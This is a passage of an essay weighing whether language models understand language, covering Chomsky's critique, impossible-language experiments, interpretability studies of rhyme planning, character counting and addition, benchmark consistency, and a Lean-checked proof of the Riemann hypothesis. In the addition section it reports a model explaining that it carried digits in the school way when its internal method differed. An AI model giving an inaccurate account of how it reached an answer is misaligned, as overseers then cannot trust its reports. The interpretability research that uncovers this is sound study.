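The gap almost vanishes for the counting rule, and Jia and colleagues conclude that large models behave much as Chomsky said. They attribute this to scale, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Qwen model has half as many parameters as the Llama model and a far smaller gap. More importantly, they did not train the Llama and Qwen models from scratch. These models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and only had to adapt to a disguised form of it, much as an adult English speaker picks up Pig Latin. The results show that modern models can learn a counting rule with little trouble, but not that they would learn an impossible language as a first language.

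People can learn such rules too, at least in a laboratory. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite a 2003 experiment in which volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Defenders of universal grammar reply that the volunteers used different parts of the brain for the impossible variant, and Hunter suggests that people may solve such tasks with general reasoning instead of their language faculty. That is plausible, but it also means that learning an impossible language does not show that a learner, whether a person or a model, lacks a special aptitude for possible ones.

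*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes using the disagreements to redesign the models. Most current models have, in effect, perfect memory for long stretches of text. A model with a weaker memory might struggle with the same languages people do, which would suggest that human memory helps shape grammar. This is a sensible way to study people, and it assumes that today's models differ from them.

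### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The op-ed gives one example of a sentence that a model might misunderstand. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one doing the talking. But "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that other people can't usefully talk to John. Chomsky and colleagues write that a program "may well" take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, perhaps by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the shorter sentence means that John ate something.

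They did not report trying it. A MetaFilter user tried it on the morning the op-ed appeared and posted the result in the forum thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT correctly answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that his stubbornness makes it hard to communicate with him.

It was a single attempt, and the user did not say which version of ChatGPT gave the answer. Marcus, who defends the op-ed's conclusion, warns in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky* that ChatGPT's output varies so much that single examples prove little in either direction. The sentence is also a poor test because Chomsky had been using it in print since the 1980s, so ChatGPT's training text may have included discussions of its meaning. New sentences with the same structure would be more informative. Still, Chomsky and his colleagues presented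 the error as something their theory would lead us to expect, and ChatGPT did not make it in the one documented trial from that day.

They expect the error because the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But most English speakers can't explain them either, since on Chomsky's own account a child's grammar is unconscious. Understanding the sentence depends on having something that works like a grammar, which a model could have without being able to describe it.

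Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, argue that the models fail at explicit analysis. One of their prompts defines "glart" as both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, then asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an especially strange example, but say that even as professional linguists they aren't sure how to answer it. They gave the prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, which produced the intended answer. It added that the answer could change if the new verb assigned its subject and object the other way round, as Spanish "me gusta" does compared with English "I like". This was a one-off trial, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that such models can't discuss syntax at all.

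The evidence about unspoken grammar is more extensive. Chomsky and colleagues write that nobody can learn the correct explanations "just by marinating in big data". In 2018 researchers seemed to confirm this when neural networks they had trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order instead of phrases. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 study in which Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data but a more realistic training objective, next-token prediction, and the models learned the rule based on phrases. Futrell and Mahowald compare the models with people, who learn to speak from sounds but know more about language than how it sounds.

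### Orbits and the law of gravity

Chomsky and colleagues' claim that models cannot tell the possible from the impossible also applies to events. They don't report how ChatGPT responded to their apple example, and its answer would have shown little, because the training text contains many explanations of why things fall. A better test uses situations that few people have written about. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to unlikely events and to impossible ones. In one pair, the impossible sentence described a brake giving a car a parking ticket, and the unlikely one described an explorer doing so. Brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are, and in pairs like this the models usually gave the impossible sentence the higher probability. Yi-1.5-9B, an open model, gave the possible event the higher probability in only 23% of such pairs.

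That is a real weakness in the probabilities, and the kind one would expect from the op-ed. But a model that gives a sentence a fairly high probability may still be able to recognise that it describes something impossible. The researchers did not ask the models whether a brake can issue a ticket.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the op-ed's own example, gravity. They trained a model of the same general type as a language model on simulated planetary orbits, which follow Newton's laws, and it became very good at predicting where each planet would go next. To find out whether the model had learned the laws, they trained it a little further on small sets of new data and looked at how it generalised. Many formulas can fit a few examples, so the one a model ends up with reveals its existing assumptions. If the model had learned Newton's laws, the functions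 it learned from the new data should have obeyed them.

When Vafa and colleagues had the model predict the force on a planet, the formula that best matched its answers was not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They conclude that the model had picked up rules of thumb that worked for the task it was trained on but did not carry over to others.

This is good evidence for part of Chomsky's argument, since it shows that a system can predict extremely well without finding the law behind what it predicts. It doesn't show that prediction never leads to such a discovery. Othello-GPT, trained in much the same way, did form a representation of the board. One likely reason is that a model can hardly predict legal moves without keeping track of the discs, whereas it can predict an orbit from its shape alone. Johannes Kepler, for example, described the planets' paths accurately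 decades before Newton explained them.

The study is weaker evidence about chatbots. The orbit model was small, was trained only on the positions of planets, and had no post-training. A general language model has been trained on thousands of textbooks that contain Newton's laws, and it can state them. It might still use rules of thumb on an unfamiliar problem, and the orbit study is a reason to check for that. But the study cannot support the op-ed's statement that the predictions of machine learning "will always be superficial and dubious".

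### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. The models learned to produce grammatical English from text, although their developers had not built a universal grammar into them. Piantadosi took this to undermine the case that children need an inborn grammar. Yang and colleagues summarise the position as the view that language models can serve as comprehensive theories of language.

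The linguist Roni Katzir replied that language models are poor theories of what people know. Ziv and colleagues mention one objection he has pressed with Danny Fox, that models do not separate what is correct from what is likely. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but very improbable, and speakers can tell the two properties apart. A language model assigns each sentence a single probability, which reflects both. This is a serious objection to reading a grammar directly off the probabilities, but it leaves open whether the model tracks grammar separately inside.

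Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz also replied to Piantadosi. They argued that children's ability to learn from so little data is what needs explaining, and that models trained on vastly more data do little to explain it. They also argued that accurate predictions aren't enough for a scientific theory, which has to offer an explanation people can interpret. Both points seem right. Piantadosi's examples show that a system can learn a great deal of grammar without a built-in universal grammar, which is a problem for anyone who said this was impossible, but they don't show that children learn it the same way.

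Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They think that language models have vindicated researchers who said that learners could get grammar from patterns of use, and that the biases which help a learner may be softer and more general than Chomsky supposed. They also write that language models do not replace linguistic theory, which still describes human language better than any model does. But they find it hard to maintain that the leading models, which can hold long, coherent conversations, do not understand language at all.

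## What the models' inner workings, mistakes and successes show

Many people who call language models autocomplete reason that developers trained the models to predict words, so predicting words is all the models do. They don't rely on Bender's argument or Chomsky's. Scott Alexander answered them in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten. He was replying to commenters on Piper's article who had said that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on prediction.

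Alexander thinks this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution produced all our faculties by selecting people for surviving and having children, yet someone working out a sum is not thinking about having children. Similarly, training favours whatever helps a model predict the next token, which leaves open what the model computes to do so.

The analogy is enough to show that the inference fails, but finding out what a model does compute takes evidence from inside it.

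Alexander also argues that people are predictors. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. On this view, children learn to add partly because adding correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander concludes that people are predictors of sense data at any level where models are next-token predictors.

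This parallel is weaker than the one with evolution. It depends on a theory of the brain that may be wrong or incomplete. One reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that people predict only in "a very limited sense", and that the description leaves out their motives for saying anything. The best objection is that brains and base models predict different things. A person who meets a tiger predicts what the tiger will do and may get hurt if the prediction is wrong, while a base model predicts what people have written about tigers. This is Bender's point again, and the parallel with the brain does not refute it. Alexander mentions the difference between tokens and sense data but leaves it for a later post.

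### Planning a rhyme

Some of the evidence from inside the models comes from two 2025 studies by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Both examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. One of them, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), looked at how the model writes a rhyming couplet.

Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it chose the rhyme, they built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", internal signals that often match a concept a person can recognise. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected it to improvise, choosing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at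 the end of the second line.

The researchers then changed the planned word inside the model. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model's own next line ended in "night". When they activated the feature for "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and when they activated "rabbit", the line ended with "a lone white rabbit". Across 25 randomly sampled poems, the model ended its line with the researchers' chosen word 70% of the time. It also adjusted the words leading up to the ending, so the lines usually still made sense. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only if the researchers made it at the line break, where the plan was.

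The model emits one token at a time, but unlike a phone's autocomplete, it can choose those tokens to suit a word that is still several tokens away.

It is less clear how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model had not planned in the other poems, or their tools missed the plan. They say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are the successes. Planting a word in a model shows what it can do with a plan but doesn't measure how often it makes one.

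Studies of other models give mixed results. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers could change the rhyme by altering internal states in many models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the internal states of all three families, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition: a plan must also influence the words before the planned one, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. Even large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets by that standard. Some models plan some of the time, which is enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor cannot plan.

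In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it used many of the same features each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Something in the model therefore stands for smallness whichever word the prompt uses. Piantadosi and Hill could call it a concept, since it plays the same role in each language. Bender could reply that it connects the three languages' words only to one another, not to anything small.

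### Counting characters and adding numbers

The second Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), examined a task that is just predicting the next token. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a line break is a token like any other. Predicting a line break requires working out how many characters the current line contains, how many it can hold and whether the next word will fit. The model can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can, because it receives only a list of numbers standing for tokens, which vary in length.

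Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every line width that the researchers tried, from 15 characters to 150, usually by the third line. They found that it keeps a running count of characters. It represents the count as a position along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and the maximum line width as a position along a similar curve. It rotates one curve against the other to detect when the two numbers are close. When the researchers replaced the internal state for 42 characters with the state for a different count, the model changed its decision about where to break the line. Erasing the six dimensions badly damaged its predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

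Alexander cites this study because nobody would guess such a mechanism from the phrase "next-token predictor". That is fair, though the particular geometry may not be common. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in three other models and found similar curves for some kinds of counting but not for others. The study Alexander cites is poor evidence of understanding, because a word processor also counts characters to wrap its lines, and nobody thinks it understands the text.

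Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar surprise in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features give a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Others give its last digit, 5, because the model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, so the model partly looks the answer up and partly works it out.

The model uses the same features when no one has asked for a sum. For example, it has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

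But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The model had described the method taught in schools, not the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues explain that it learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it did by imitating the explanations in its training text. "Parrot" is a reasonable word for the model when it explains addition, though not when it adds. The result is also a problem for Bubeck's suggestion that conversation is the way to find out how deeply a model understands, because a model can fluently describe a method it hasn't used.

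### Silly mistakes

People also infer from the models' mistakes that the models understand nothing. Alexander satirized this argument in 2025 in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The piece is a fictional podcast hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers in real life. The guests are God, who has just created human beings, and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, who refused to bow to a creature made of clay.

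Iblis has been testing the humans. He grants that they sometimes get the right answer to a math problem but denies that "they truly understand math", because an unfamiliar problem of the same kind confuses them. He says they match superficial patterns "without any kind of world-model". God, answering like the head of an AI company, says that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once and do better in "Thinking Mode", with something to write on.

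The mistakes that Iblis brings up are well known from psychology and from riddles:

- In the Linda problem, devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about a woman who was politically active as a student. Most then say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. God objects that the wording is misleading, as some psychologists have too.
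- In the surgeon riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy says, "He's my son." Many people are baffled, because it doesn't occur to them that the surgeon is his mother. Iblis says that humans complete any story about a surgeon with the string "man".
- The "Authority Figure" prompt, which makes humans far more willing to do harm, recalls Stanley Milgram's experiments. Milgram's volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a man in charge told them to.

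The joke works as an argument because people make these silly mistakes and still understand things. The mistakes alone therefore don't prove that models understand nothing. Anyone who wants to argue from models' errors has to explain how they differ from people's.

The satire does not show that the models understand, because a faulty pocket calculator makes mistakes too. It also does not address Bender's argument, which is based on what the training data lack, not on mistakes.

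A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that a lifetime of learning how other people go wrong gives us almost no help in predicting how an "alien intelligence" will. This is a good reason to be careful about relying on a model, but a mind could fail in unfamiliar ways and still understand a great deal.

Inconsistency is a better candidate. We doubt that a pupil understands a problem if they get it right today and wrong tomorrow, or fail when the teacher changes a detail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models for this with 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each group started from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses.

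The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and different variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Random errors would explain part of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would give four right answers in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The five models also got every group right at least once when they had several attempts, so they mostly have the ability but sometimes fail to use it. Moreover, 73% of all the models' wrong answers were on visual perception, and failing to notice something in a photograph, such as a wisp of steam, is different from misunderstanding the word for it.

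People aren't perfectly reliable on simple questions either. *FlowBench* (2026) tests people and models on the positions of objects in a scene. On questions such as which of two things is closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2%, although the two answered different subsets of the questions. When a movement changed the correct answer, people's accuracy fell to 68.5%, mainly because they did not update their picture of the scene. The same mistake by a language model could be taken as evidence that it lacks a world model.

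The gap between people and models has narrowed even on questions that researchers chose because people did better. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles, the human score is 83.7%, based on only nine participants. The benchmark's makers have now crossed out a sentence on its page saying that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. Anyone who still argues from mistakes, like the one about the kiwis, needs examples from current models.

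### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Defenders of the models, by contrast, argue that a system that solves hard problems must understand them. Their best example dates from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that the number of primes up to any number *n* is very close to what one would get if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, with an error of at most roughly √*n*. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

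Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote about the proof within hours, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title is ironic, but many readers took it literally and scolded him for belittling the models, so he added a note explaining the joke. Its target is people who use "stochastic parrot" to mean that language models can only repeat what they have read. The joke works because nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training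 text.

The joke is less effective against Bender. A Lean checker applies rules to symbols without any concept of a prime number. A correct Lean proof is therefore correct as form, and form is what Bender says language models learn. But she also says that a chatbot's output makes sense only because the reader interprets it. That claim cannot explain this success, because the checkers accepted the proof before anyone had read and understood all of it.

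The proof is strong evidence that Claude can apply the concepts of number theory to a previously unsolved problem. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and on that view this ability would be most of what it takes to understand number theory. The proof is not evidence either way under Bender and Koller's definition of understanding, because proving a theorem does not require recovering what anyone meant to say.

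The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that people have misread it. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. This objection concerns Claude's understanding, because any insight that came from Alpöge is not evidence about Claude. It applies less well to other recent results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the proof with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

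Marcus adds that the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and turned out to be useful for little else. He may be right that success in mathematics will not carry over to fields where answers are harder to check. That would limit how widely the models' abilities extend, but it is little evidence of whether Claude understood the mathematics. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for many kinds of work.

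Other critics object that people do not understand the proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp, share and learn from. Such a proof lets people check the result without trusting anyone, and gives them ideas they can use. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complains that no human being can claim "even to understand" the document. Aaronson admires the result but expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

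These are reasonable things to want from mathematics, but they are not evidence about Claude. Someone could accept De Toffoli and Duede's definition and refuse to call Alpöge's code a proof without knowing whether the model that helped write it understood anything. Their complaint may also be temporary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein is also drafting a guide for human readers with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen steps that it does not prove outright.
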